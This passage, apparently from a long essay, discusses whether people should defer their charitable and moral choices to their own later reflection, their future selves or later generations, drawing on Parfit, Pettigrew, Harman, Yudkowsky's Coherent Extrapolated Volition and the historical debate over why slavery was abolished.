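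Gloor argues that people have to make value judgements to set up their reflection. He imagines an ideal place to think, such as a mansion by a lake with a superintelligent AI adviser and simulated copies of yourself that can try out other lives. You would still have to decide whom to invite, which arguments to hear first and whether to alter your own mind. With no urgent problems around you, you might lose the desperation that leads some people to devote their lives to helping others. You could also spend centuries in simulated pleasure and forget why you came. Gloor asks why, if you trust your judgement about how to manage all this, you wouldn't trust it on more familiar moral questions.

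Reflection may also fail to produce an answer. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if their beliefs and psychology don't determine a single set of values. He compares the ideal of doing good to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter train for different bodies, and neither has misunderstood fitness. Someone who wants to do good may similarly have to choose one version of it, knowing that equally thoughtful people will choose others. The choice may keep feeling arbitrary however long they wait to make it.

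In a comment on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objects that he is still confused about basic questions, such as the nature of consciousness, and that he may later be able to enhance his intelligence and understand arguments he can't follow now. He also asks how he could keep a conviction if he later heard a persuasive argument against it, short of refusing to listen. Gloor replies that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that people can have convictions and still revise them through a process they endorse.

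The reply shows that people can have convictions and still keep an open mind, but Wei Dai's worry about acting in ignorance remains, because people usually can't take back a donation if they later give up the conviction behind it. Gloor partly allows for this, since he thinks people have good reason to keep deferring to reflection if they suspect their picture of the moral options is badly incomplete. Someone can therefore commit to an aim and still hold back some of the money.

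Gloor thinks some early commitments are unreasonable even if anti-realism is true. He holds that anti-realists can be wrong about their values in ways that matter to them. People are better placed to commit if they know the main rival views well enough to explain them as their supporters would. He adds that the chance that realism is true does not automatically outweigh such an informed conviction. If there are several defensible moral views and you already hold one, giving it up for further reflection is a loss. How much you should defer therefore depends on how likely you think realism is.

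### My reflection and society's conclusions

Even if the Victorian decides to follow her own reflection as far as she can, she has no direct reason to follow what people in 2100 conclude. In the schema, *P* starts from her concerns. People in 2100 will start from theirs, and they may prefer a different way of reflecting. Their conclusions are useful to her only as evidence of what she would have concluded, and this evidence weakens as they become less like her.

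In the Forethought essay on convergence, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a subjectivist should not expect society to arrive at a view they would endorse. Their main reason is that ethics has many "free parameters", questions that people can answer differently without making any mistake about facts or logic. These include what makes a life go well, whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade one good against another, and exactly how quickly returns diminish.

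Two people can agree on a moral theory and still disagree about what is valuable. Suppose both have become classical utilitarians, so they want the greatest possible total of happiness minus suffering. They still have to agree on what happiness is and on which kinds of brain, or other physical structure, produce it most efficiently. Even if they agree that a computer could have experiences, they need to agree on which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. If realism is false, nothing in the experiences themselves shows how valuable they are, so two careful people may rank them very differently.

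Suppose Ann thinks the best experience is deep calm and Ben thinks it is rapture. With advanced technology, either could turn a fortune into 100 units of their favourite experience, but Ann would value Ben's result at only 10. By her values, keeping just 11% of the money for calm would be better than giving Ben all of it. Today the disagreement would hardly matter, because both would pay to treat pain and depression. Forethought expects such agreement to break down as people run out of cheap improvements that almost everyone wants and become able to produce exactly what they value most.

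People also have to choose how to reflect. They must decide how to resolve conflicts among their beliefs, whether consistency matters much to them, how to weigh their intuitions against a theory's simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Forethought argues that belief in a single correct way of reflecting, which would remove these differences, fits poorly with the usual motive for subjectivism, which is suspicion of objective moral standards. If you don't endorse someone else's favoured process, it is hard to see why you should follow it.

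According to Forethought, people may agree as much as they do now partly because they have reflected so little. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres will still be near each other, but if they each walk 100 miles, they may end up far apart. If every step were random, the typical distance between them would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps would leave them ten times as far apart. Real reflection is only partly random. Correcting a false belief about witches, for example, would move most people in the same direction, so some differences will shrink even as others grow.

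Forethought sets a high standard for agreement because it asks whether the future will achieve most of the value it could. A donor deciding whether to hand over money needs much less agreement. A Victorian who puts *m*, the worth of her present aims, at 0.5 and *n*, the worth of later people's aims, at 0.6 should hand the money over, even though later people will never fully agree with her. The free-parameters argument gives her reason to expect *n* to be well below 1, but it does not show that *n* is below *m*.

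She could also reserve the money and tell her trustees to do what she would have wanted if she had known what they know. They could then correct her aims without replacing them with their own, but they would have to guess how she would have reflected. Yudkowsky warns against such guessing in everyday life, even though a friend, unlike a dead founder, can protest. He thinks that people who want to help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at this kind of prediction and too ready to interfere for someone's own good.

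### Valuing other people's reflection

Some people defer to others because they want others to work out their own values. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, defends this attitude in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He thinks a small group whose AI gives it the power to shape humanity's future should prevent a catastrophe, then leave the larger question to a process that allows for moral growth, rather than lock in its own opinions or those of any nation or generation. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals 2,000 years ago.

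Soares's reasons do not require realism. He says that his reflective values include fairness and people's ability to choose their own future, so his idealised self would probably hand the decision to humanity. He therefore guesses that it would make little or no difference whether an AI followed his extrapolated wishes or humanity's.

A Victorian with the same values could leave money to later people without expecting them to agree with her. She wants them to be free to choose, so *n* may be high even if they reject most of her other aims. Someone who, on reflection, would care only about saving souls doesn't have this reason to leave them money.

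Yudkowsky's 2004 essay proposes that an AI predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people altogether. If he did stop, he would be horrified by his decision. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

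The proposal doesn't need everyone to agree about everything. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability in what someone would want and "muddle" for conflicting wishes. Spread, muddle and distance all reduce the AI's influence. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Where people's future choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave their options open.

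LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He thought the essay confused a procedure for starting an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

### Choosing where to start

In the discussion under Soares's essay, a critic argues that no way of letting values develop is neutral. The same people could reach different conclusions under different methods of reflection, and our preferences about those methods are values too, so whoever picks the method will influence the result. The critic thinks this is fine, as long as nobody claims to have been neutral.

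A defender of the essay replies that Soares always meant to rely on human values, and wants to stop the people who control a powerful AI from favouring their present opinions over everyone else's, including opinions that people would form later. The defender expects few arbitrary choices to matter for high-stakes questions such as whether slavery is wrong, and thinks people who disagree about smaller things can live differently. If Forethought is right about the free parameters, the defender is too optimistic about how to use enormous resources, but may be right about slavery.

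Yudkowsky's proposal depends on several such choices. It includes only human beings, so animals count only if people would care about them after reflection. It also counts how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, though the 10% would lose a simple vote. The designers cannot ask humanity which rule to use without first deciding how to count the answers. Yudkowsky would let the AI's procedure rewrite itself based on what people would want, but the first version would still determine what counts as an improvement.

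So Soares and Yudkowsky both still choose a starting point, though they leave later people far more room than someone who fixes the outcome. A Victorian who leaves her fortune to an elected assembly decides who will vote and how to count the votes, but the assembly could then pay for missions, hospitals, or something she would never have considered.

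## Whether one's own later values have a claim now

Deferring should be easiest when the later agent is oneself, because people do not have to trust a stranger and will live with the result. But values change within a life as well as between generations, and people can sometimes foresee the change.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise never to agree, even if he changes his mind and begs her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and wants her to think of a husband who has lost them as someone else.

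In middle age the Russian asks his wife to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise. People can normally release others from promises made to them. Similarly, a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order can still tell them to retreat. The usual exceptions involve clouded judgement, as when a smoker has asked a friend to refuse him cigarettes. The Russian's judgement is sound, but Parfit thinks his wife may still regard herself as bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married and believes only he could release her.

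People could abuse the language of successive selves. Parfit notes that someone who robbed a bank this morning cannot plausibly blame a past self. The language fits better when few psychological connections, such as continuing memories, ideals and character traits, remain. Parfit suggests that a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize may no longer deserve punishment for injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty.

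The promise determines what the wife should do in middle age. When the young man signs the document, he has to decide whether his later wishes give him any reason to keep some of the land.

### Later tastes and later ideals

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons are timeless. If you will have a reason to speak Italian when you are in Rome next spring, you have a reason to learn it now, whether or not you want to. Nagel thought that someone who ignores such reasons fails to see the present as one time among others in a single life.

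Nagel did not conclude that every later value has a claim now. He imagined a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he treats both sets of values as preferences, he should keep open a path to respectability. But he may be so sure his later values are worthless that he gives them no weight.

Parfit explains why the second response can be reasonable. Some desires rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting, while others are mere desires. Someone who gave equal weight to present and future ideals would have to count what they think contemptible as heavily as what they think right. Parfit finds this clearly irrational and compares it with belief, where you have to reason from what you now think true. You can sensibly say that the earth is round and that you may one day stop believing it, but not that the earth is round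 and you don't believe it.

Mere desires, unlike moral views, can't be mistaken. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the rides today but probably won't at ninety. His later distaste wouldn't be a mistake, and it largely determines whether the trip would do him any good, so he should save his money. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to effective charities, but he expects that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he thinks this later preference will be a moral mistake, he can discount it on that ground, which Erik can't do with his later dislike of the rides.

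The Russian's change of heart might involve both a new taste for comfort and a new belief that landlords deserve their estates. The taste would give him some reason to provide for his later comfort, though his concern for the peasants may outweigh it. He can dismiss the belief as false.

Someone who regards their own ideals as idiosyncratic can't give this reply. A simple subjectivist can't call the later ideals mistaken just because they differ, but can still ignore them, since simple subjectivism holds that only present preferences matter. The subjectivist needs a further reason to care about later tastes too, and most people have one because they now want their lives to go well.

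Parfit also considers people who expect to grow wiser. If you can predict a particular change of mind and think your later view will be better justified, you have in effect already changed your mind. This applies only to changes you can predict in detail. The young Russian might expect to understand land reform better at fifty without knowing what he will then think of it. That would give him a reason to leave part of the decision open, even though his present ideals still determine what he thinks best.

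### Trusting a later belief

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a precise rule for trusting one's later beliefs in 1984, and called it Reflection. It concerns credence, a person's confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. If *Cr*<sub>0</sub>(*A*) is your credence in *A* now and *Cr*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) is your credence later, Reflection requires that

*Cr*<sub>0</sub>(*A* | *Cr*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

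Your present credence in *A*, conditional on your later having credence *r* in it, should be *r*. It follows that your present credence should equal your expected future credence. If you think tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave you 90% or 30% confident that it will rain on Saturday, you should be 60% confident today.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which you should not now adopt the credence you expect to have later. In one, you know that you will take a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. In another, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will forget this meal. Later you will remember only that you have spaghetti at one dinner in ten, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. Van Fraassen (1995) had replied to earlier critics that their examples mainly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw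 that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement.

Briggs's own example is closer to a change of values. An agnostic is considering a university where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe, and expects that studying there would lead to a 90% credence that God exists. This prediction is not evidence that God exists, because the university would change the agnostic's standards of evidence without providing any evidence.

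Briggs therefore restricts the rule. You should obey Reflection if you are certain that you will learn only truths and will update on them correctly, by adopting the credence you already assigned conditional on what you learn. If you are nearly certain of both, you should come close to obeying Reflection.

Van Fraassen had defended the unrestricted rule by showing that anyone who breaks it can lose money for certain. Before taking the drug, you might sell for one cent a ticket that pays a dollar if you can fly. Once drugged, you would buy the ticket back for 99 cents, leaving you 98 cents poorer whether or not you can fly. Briggs replies that such a loss reveals doubt about one's later self, not inconsistency in one's present beliefs. Similarly, the young Russian and his later self might pay lawyers to undo each other's work without either being confused.

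### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide by asking what they will later be glad to have done. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks whether a version of Reflection for desires could justify this habit. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, and you won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what is valuable, you should have that preference now.

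The reasoning works well when Harman is choosing between finishing a paper and going to a film. She expects to be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, and concludes that she should work. But a fourteen-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad she did. Harman thinks the girl should still wait, because both her life and her ability to care for a child will be much better in a few years.

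Parents of a deaf baby face a similar choice about cochlear implants, which enable many deaf people to perceive speech. If they decline the operation, they may come to love an adult whose character was shaped by deafness, and be glad they declined. Harman argues that their later gladness doesn't show they should decline. She applies the same argument to someone who likes challenging authority and knows that joining the army reserves would make them value obedience. In her view, their later approval of their new character is no reason to enlist.

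Harman thinks the later preferences are reasonable, not distorted by love. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise. A mother who had her child at fourteen can reasonably be glad she did because she loves this particular child, even if she admits that waiting would have been better overall. Before she conceives, there is no such child for her to love, so she does not yet have the reason that will later support her preference.

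Desires differ from beliefs here because beliefs aim at the truth, which is the same tomorrow as today, while what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love and who they have become, which can change. Later gladness is still useful evidence when it comes from seeing that an option was better, as in Harman's example of working on her paper. It isn't useful evidence if the person will be glad only because of an attachment, misleading evidence or an inability to identify with the person they would otherwise have been.

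The strength of a later feeling does not give it a claim on the present choice either. Harman describes Mary, who is only just coping with four children and knows that a fifth would make the whole family worse off. Mary should not have the child, even though she would be intensely glad if she did and only mildly glad of a prudent decision if she didn't.

Harman concludes that Reflection for desires is false and that there is no longer any motivation for a narrower version. The second conclusion may be premature, since Reflection for beliefs also has counterexamples, and Briggs saves it by restricting it. On a realist view, an ideal includes a belief about what is good, so the restricted rule applies directly to that belief. The mother in Harman's example is glad that she had her child young, but she can still believe that waiting would have been better. Someone trying to learn from a later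 self should therefore ask what that self will judge to be better, which may differ from what it will be glad about.

### Comparing the possible futures

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks that even in ordinary cases, predicting you will be glad of a choice shows little about whether to make it, because the prediction describes only one of the possible futures. You might be glad if you worked on your paper this evening, but equally glad if you spent the time with an old friend.

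Howard mainly discusses parents who decide for their children. One of her examples is an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a boy to make him walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but he could not have ruled out that his son would approve only because so few other lives remained open to him. If he had left the boy's legs alone, the boy would also have been glad, and the father would have had no such reason to distrust his approval. Comparing the two futures therefore supports leaving the legs alone.

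On Howard's account, a decision is well supported if the person it affects would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. When the person would be glad either way, their later attitudes do not settle the question. Howard thinks this is true of cochlear implants, so parents have to decide about them on other grounds. Unlike Harman, Howard does not assume that it is worse to be deaf than to hear.

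People can also expect regret whatever they do. Pettigrew's Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards until the novel no longer met them. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't, and if she doesn't, she will wish she had. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) discusses someone who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. Bykvist argues that you should judge a life by how you would feel about it while leading it, not by how you would feel about it while leading a different one. His theory compares how much a person would like each life, whereas Howard avoids ranking degrees of gladness because the decision may shape the standard by which the person is glad.

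Howard's comparison counts only reasonable gladness and regret. The Russian's middle-aged self will be glad if he keeps the land and sorry if he gives it away, which would favour keeping it if those feelings were reasonable. The young man thinks that a landlord's regret would be unreasonable, so he cannot use the comparison without first judging the ideals in dispute.

### The standing of later selves

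A later self may have a claim whether or not it is wiser. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) argues that present and future selves are equally agents and so have an equal claim to pursue their own principles. The present self has more power only because it comes first. Viganò compares the future self to a child, whose parents can close off important options before the child can object.

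Viganò concludes that people have a duty to preserve the conditions their later selves will need for any way of life, such as health, education and an adequate income. A young athlete may train for a professional career but should also get an education that leaves other careers open. People need not keep every option open, and other moral considerations can outweigh the duty. The Russian could therefore give away his estates, and with them his older self's chance to be a great landlord, provided that his older self would still have enough to live on and pursue other plans.

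In *The Politics of the Self*, Lenman (2009) develops a more demanding ideal, on which people should try to direct their lives in ways they could accept at every point in them. Lenman compares this to the political task of finding terms that different citizens can accept. The Russian can't meet the ideal, because his younger self despises what his older self will value. Lenman also allows people to disregard a self whose outlook is unreasonable. A former neo-Nazi who now holds humane views need not justify his life to his younger self, and it would be foolish to stay a Nazi just to be consistent. But the middle-aged Russian may regard his youthful socialism as equally foolish, and his younger self will disagree.

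Some philosophers think that past desires have a claim too. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) considers an ideal of the prudent life that coordinates past, present and future desires. Parfit offers a difficult case for this view from his own life. From age seven to twenty-four, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He never came to think poetry less worthwhile, but he found it hard to believe that his old desire still gave him a strong reason to write poems.

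### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves, with the present self making the group's current decisions. Each self assigns a value, or utility, to each possible outcome. For each outcome, the person multiplies each self's utility by that self's weight and adds the results to get the outcome's value for the group. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected value for the group, using their present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

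The following figures are invented to show how this method works for the young Russian and his middle-aged self. His ideals are assumed to fade whatever he does.

| Option | Value to the young man | Value to the older man | Average with equal weights | Average with 75% weight on the young man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give away all the land | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Give away half | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.25 |
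| Keep all the land | 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

If the young man and his older self get equal weight, he should give away half the land, although neither self likes that option best. He should give away all of it if the young man's weight is more than about 73%, and keep all of it if that weight is less than about 36%.

The result also depends on being able to compare the selves' utilities. If the older man's figures were all twice as large, keeping the land would score highest with equal weights. One proposal that Pettigrew considers, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. This would restore the compromise here, but it would give a self that hardly cares about a decision as much influence as one that cares intensely.

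The weights are even harder to justify. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew writes that we owe future selves some weight because our decisions affect them, and may owe past selves some weight if they made sacrifices that benefit us. He lets the present self favour its own values a little, but admits that these duties leave a lot of "wiggle room". The Russian's decision changes twice as the weights vary across their possible range, so a vague duty to give his older self some weight does not settle what he should do.

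One could average the values of present and later selves, giving more weight to selves with closer psychological connections to the present one. If sharing values is one of those connections, a later self will lose influence just because it disagrees, and the average will stay close to what the person already wants.

A person must also decide how much weight to give the values of selves that the decision would create. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. The conservation job suits her present values, but police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If she counts only how well each job would suit the values she would have while doing it, she should join the police. If she also gives any substantial weight to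 her present values, she should choose conservation.

According to the University of Bristol's description of the project, Pettigrew's method resembles combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels. These scientists are all estimating the same quantity, so averaging their views can reduce error. A realist might average the ideals of different selves for the same reason, giving more weight to whichever self is more likely to be right. But for a subjectivist, the selves are not estimating the same thing, so the average is a compromise and needs a defence based on fairness.

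Parfit's objection to equal weighting applies to any such compromise. Someone who expects to become a neo-Nazi has no apparent reason to give those later ideals even 10% of the weight. They can set the weight at zero, but only by judging the later ideals by their present ones. Averaging is much more plausible for tastes, as when a young couple chooses between a flat near the nightclubs and a house they will prefer in ten years.

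### When a subjectivist should listen

Subjectivists need a different explanation of why later reasons sometimes matter now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, Yonatan Shemmer considers a careless young hiker who leaps between rocks at the edge of a cliff. If he falls, he will suffer terribly and curse his younger self, but he says he doesn't care about this now.

The philosopher David Sobel thinks that subjectivists can still criticise the hiker. His principle is that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. Sobel argues that the principle serves your concerns. Shemmer replies that this assumes what Sobel needs to prove, namely that future concerns already count. They don't count now just because the later person is you. Your birthday in ten years will be yours, but that gives you no reason to celebrate it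 today. The principle also doesn't specify how much weight to give later reasons, and people who give them very different weights don't all seem irrational.

Shemmer holds that only present concerns are fundamental sources of reasons, but that people often misjudge their present concerns. Temptation, anger or social pressure can make something seem to matter more to them than it does. The hiker may care a great deal about his future health but be too excited to notice. Shemmer calls this the guise of caring.

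People can guard against such mistakes by giving their future reasons what Shemmer calls constitutional protection. He describes Ilya, a twenty-year-old about to go on a road trip with friends. Ilya knows that his friends may urge him to drive too fast, and that under pressure he will underrate how much he cares about avoiding an accident. He therefore adopts a policy of treating his future suffering as an important reason and giving less weight to any desire that conflicts with it.

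Ilya protects his policy even when he has time to reconsider it, because more time won't help him if he starts from a distorted view of what he cares about. An ordinary resolution would lose its force as soon as he had that time. The protection need not be absolute. If repealing a law takes two-thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote for repeal counts for three-quarters as much as usual, but enough votes can still repeal it. Similarly, a strong enough present desire can override Ilya's policy.

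Future reasons deserve this protection to the extent that a person tends to misjudge how much the future matters to them on a particular subject. The policy will sometimes lead people to act against their true concerns, but it can still be rational if they have good reason to think it will help. The account fits temptation well, but it gives a later self no independent authority. If the young Russian is a socialist only because his friends are, and actually cares more about his family's security, he should give weight to his later wish for the land. If he truly cares most about the peasants, that wish gives him no reason to hold back.

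### What carries over to other people

The arguments about ideals depend very little on whether the later judge is you. Parfit considers the sceptical thought that it is arrogant to assume your present ideals are the right ones. If it is, then it is equally arrogant to prefer your own ideals to those of other people who are just as likely to be right. But if you may favour your own ideals over theirs, you may also favour your present ideals over your later ones. Being the same person does not make your later self a better judge than an equally well-informed stranger. A Victorian who would trust her own judgement at seventy, because she will know more by then, should equally trust anyone else who will know as much and judge as well.

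Special concern for one's own future matters more for tastes. Erik considers what he will enjoy at ninety because he cares about his own life in a way he doesn't care about most other people's. A donor who cares about later people's welfare has a similar reason to consider what they will enjoy, and should not build them a concert hall if they will have no interest in concerts. But someone may care a great deal about their own old age and very little about people in the twenty-second century, so prudence alone does not support giving money to later generations.

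Harman's warning about gladness also applies to other people. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses governments that steer people's choices without forcing them, on the understanding that those people will approve. Sometimes they approve afterwards only because the choice has changed their values. People who grew up in a society shaped partly by a founder's money may approve of the founder for the same reason. They may also be glad of events without which they would never have been born. Neither attitude is good evidence that the founder chose well.

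Memory gives a later self an advantage over later generations. At fifty, the Russian can remember what it was like to be a socialist and why the peasants' poverty moved him. People a century later can know his ideals only from what he and others wrote down. If he rejects socialism while still clearly remembering its appeal, his rejection may be better evidence for his younger self than theirs would be. But memory can fail, as in Briggs's spaghetti case, and someone who has grown comfortable may remember youthful ideals as sillier than they were.

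A person can usually abandon an earlier plan, which is why the Russian needs a legal document and his wife's promise. Founders of trusts need outside help for the same reason. But someone who binds their future self is at least restricting a later part of their own life, whereas a founder restricts other people who never had a say. The more the Russian regards his older self as another man, the less he can claim to be governing only himself.

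The debt to past selves that Pettigrew describes resembles the debt to earlier generations that Madison raised in his reply to Jefferson. The middle-aged Russian owes his younger self little debt of this kind, because he inherited the land from his family.

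## Whether later moral opinion is better or only different

The realist case for leaving resources to later people depends on their having better aims, and the best evidence of this is how moral opinion has changed so far. If past changes were mostly discoveries, a donor can hope for more, but if they were mostly changes of fashion or adjustments to new ways of making a living, later people may want different things without knowing more about what is worth wanting.

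### Judging the past by the present

Most people in rich democracies think that moral opinion has improved since 1800, but they would probably think so however it had changed. People learn their values from the society they grow up in, then use those values to judge earlier societies. Forethought calls it trivial that values have trended towards modern values. If the slave trade had survived and abolitionism had died out, people today would probably count the end of abolitionism as progress.

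Our approval of past changes in moral opinion is therefore very weak evidence that they were improvements. Suppose you think it equally likely that opinion has improved since 1800 and that it has only drifted. There is perhaps a 99% chance that we would now approve of the change if it was an improvement, and perhaps a 95% chance if it was only drift. Learning that we do approve should then raise your confidence in improvement from 50% to about 51%.

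People who think slavery is wrong can point to what it does to the enslaved, without mentioning what their own century believes, so this circularity is no reason to doubt that they are right. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use history as evidence that moral opinion tends to improve. Astronomers can show that their theories are better than Ptolemy's by predicting eclipses, which a follower of Ptolemy could check by watching the sky. Moral views make no such predictions, so we have to look at how people changed their minds.

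### Evidence of improvement

Two and a half centuries ago slavery was legal in most of the world, and now it is legal nowhere. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire from 1833. Ethiopia abolished slavery in 1942, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1980. Over the same period women won the vote and legal equality in most countries, and civil rights movements ended many forms of legal discrimination. Democracy also became more respectable. Forethought notes that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

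Surveys show a similar pattern over a shorter period. The World Values Survey has asked national samples similar questions in successive rounds since 1981. According to Forethought, the results indicate that as societies industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge work, people generally move from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values and from "survival" to "self-expression" values. Roughly, they defer less to religion and authority, and care less about security and more about personal freedom. Each round questions new people, so the survey can show that a population's answers have shifted, but not whether anyone had a good reason for changing their mind.

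A believer in moral progress needs to explain why such changes would make opinion more reliable. One possible explanation is education, since better-informed people have fewer false beliefs about who is dangerous, inferior or possessed by demons. Another is wider contact, because people who have lived among foreigners find it harder to believe that foreigners feel no grief. The most persuasive explanation may be that more of the people a practice harms can now take part in the argument. They know what it does to them and have no motive to overlook it.

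History supports these explanations only in part. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that he gave no credence to the idea that growing wealth and education turned people against slavery. The richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and Rome was extremely wealthy and one of the largest slaveholding societies in history.

Even people who had been enslaved or held captive did not always conclude that nobody should suffer it. The historian David Eltis gives several examples in *Abolition and Identity in the very Long Run*. Barbary pirates enslaved the Earl of Inchiquin on his way to govern Jamaica, a slave colony, and he later took up the post anyway. James Irving, a slave-ship captain, was held captive after a shipwreck in Africa and then commanded another slave voyage. Several Yoruba people whom the British had freed became slave traders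 when they got home.

### Other explanations of the same trend

Forethought describes three ways in which values could have converged without people getting better at ethics. The first is luck. Liberal values may have spread in one great wave, when other values could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian.

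Economic conditions may also favour some values. If tolerant and egalitarian societies grow richer in economies based on office and factory work, their values will spread whether or not those values are correct, and the trend could reverse when the economy changes. Forethought expects that advanced AI may leave human labour with no economic value, and people whose work nobody needs may find it harder to insist on equal treatment.

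The third explanation is pressure to conform. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against polygamy, which had been a defining practice of his church. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. Outward conformity can become sincere belief within a generation or two, so the sincerity of a belief is weak evidence of how it began.

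The newer values could still be better even if any of these explanations is correct. Japan, for example, may have adopted a better system of government because it lost a war. But luck, economic advantage and pressure could have spread bad values just as well, so if they explain most of the trend, the trend gives us little reason to expect the next change to be for the better.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

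Believers in moral progress cite abolition more often than any other example, and historians have argued for eighty years about why it happened. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were in decline and its new industrialists no longer needed them. If Williams was right, changing moral opinion contributed little to abolition.

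In 1977 the historian Seymour Drescher published a book attacking the claim of decline. Most specialists now agree with him that slavery was still very profitable. Slave traders took more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any earlier decade except the 1780s. To pass the 1833 act, Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the Treasury's yearly spending. Brown knows of no case in the Americas of slaveholders giving up slavery because it had become unprofitable. Some colonies, such as Barbados, did become less profitable, and Brown thinks economic historians still have work to do on the links between slavery and industry, but few of them defend the simple economic explanation.

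If profit did not end slavery, would changing opinion have ended it without the campaign that began in London in 1787? Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the campaign depended on the American Revolution. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown describes an earlier conspiracy of silence, which suited everyone in the British Empire except the enslaved. Slavery became a political issue during the quarrel over American independence because each side found it a convenient accusation. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters.

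Brown thinks the unlikely step was the appearance of an organised movement against slavery, which had no precedent. Once one existed, each generation had to fight over slavery again, and he thinks some legal attack on it became far more likely. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely from the standpoint of the eighteenth. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he is more cautious. He says today's consensus was not inevitable but declines to call it unlikely.

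Brown's argument is mainly about circumstances rather than heroes. He considers Thomas Clarkson, who was only 23 or 24 when the English campaign began, its most important figure. But he thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) contrasts Brown's emphasis on how unusual the moment was with MacAskill's emphasis, in that book, on what activists chose to do with it. Both deny that abolition was bound to happen, but only MacAskill's account makes it depend heavily on particular people.

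Eltis thinks the break in the 1780s looks less sudden when seen as part of a much longer change. Every slaveholding society had rules about whom it could enslave. By the time of the Atlantic trade, western Europeans no longer enslaved one another, and on his account abolition extended the same protection to everyone. Attitudes to violence had also been changing for centuries, as Europeans developed rules for treating prisoners of war and worried more about cruelty.

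Eltis's most unusual evidence comes from the names of slave ships. In the eighteenth century, British and American owners named slave ships *Liberty*, and one American slave ship was called the *Fourth of July*. Eltis finds no sign that anyone intended irony. Such names had disappeared by the last years of the trade, from 1850 to 1867. Names that referred to Africans also changed, from general ones such as *Negro* in 1556 to those of individuals, beginning with the *King Amboe* in 1724. This is some evidence that Europeans had begun to see Africans as particular people, but it is indirect. The individuals were mostly rulers and merchants who sold slaves, and Europeans could respect a trading partner without caring about his captives.

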